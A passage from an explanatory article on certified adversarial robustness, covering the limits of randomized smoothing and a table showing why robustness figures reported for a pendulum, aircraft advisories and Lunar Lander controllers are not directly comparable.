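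For a dozen sensors, the guaranteed radius is two thirds of the noise's standard deviation, which could be useful in practice. For the Atari screen, it is smaller than one brightness level. But having few sensors helps only when the budget applies to each step separately. If one budget covers a run of 1,000 steps, the same dozen sensors are as hard to protect as an image.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, show that the limit applies to methods that use only how often each label occurs under the noise. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes the limit as a trade-off, since a large radius is possible if the classifier gives up accuracy on clean inputs. Later work avoids the limit by collecting more information. Double sampling also measures the classifier's behaviour under a second noise distribution. According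 to *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024), this can give a 2-norm radius that grows with √n, so the converted infinity-norm radius no longer shrinks. These results concern classifiers, and a controller that faces an adaptive attacker would need a new proof.

### Three figures that look comparable

Barbara and colleagues' pendulum withstood attacks of size 0.11. Katz and colleagues proved that three aircraft advisories stay the same for perturbations of size 0.1. Li, Panda and Xiang certified returns in Lunar Lander for budgets of up to 1, a result that looks about ten times as robust as the other two.

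| | Pendulum | Aircraft advisory | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported size | 0.11 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Norm | 2 | Infinity | 2 |
| Budget covers | Each step | One decision | Whole run |
| Units | Radians and radians per second | Fraction of each input's scale | The simulator's own units |
| Evidence | Survived a gradient attack | Proof | Statistical certificate for a policy with added noise |
| Result | Pendulum stays upright | Advisory stays the same | Return stays above a stated minimum |
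| Infinity-norm size per reading | 0.078 at every step | 0.1, once | 0.025 at every step |

The last row divides 0.11 by √2 because the pendulum has two readings. Lunar Lander has eight readings per step, so a 200-step landing has 1,600 in total and the divisor is √1,600, or 40. Lunar Lander's figure, the largest reported, therefore becomes the smallest after conversion. The converted sizes still can't be used to rank the three controllers, because a radian, a fraction of 60,000 feet and a simulator's unit of height have no common scale, and because the minimum return certified for Lunar Lander at a budget of 1 may be too low to be useful.
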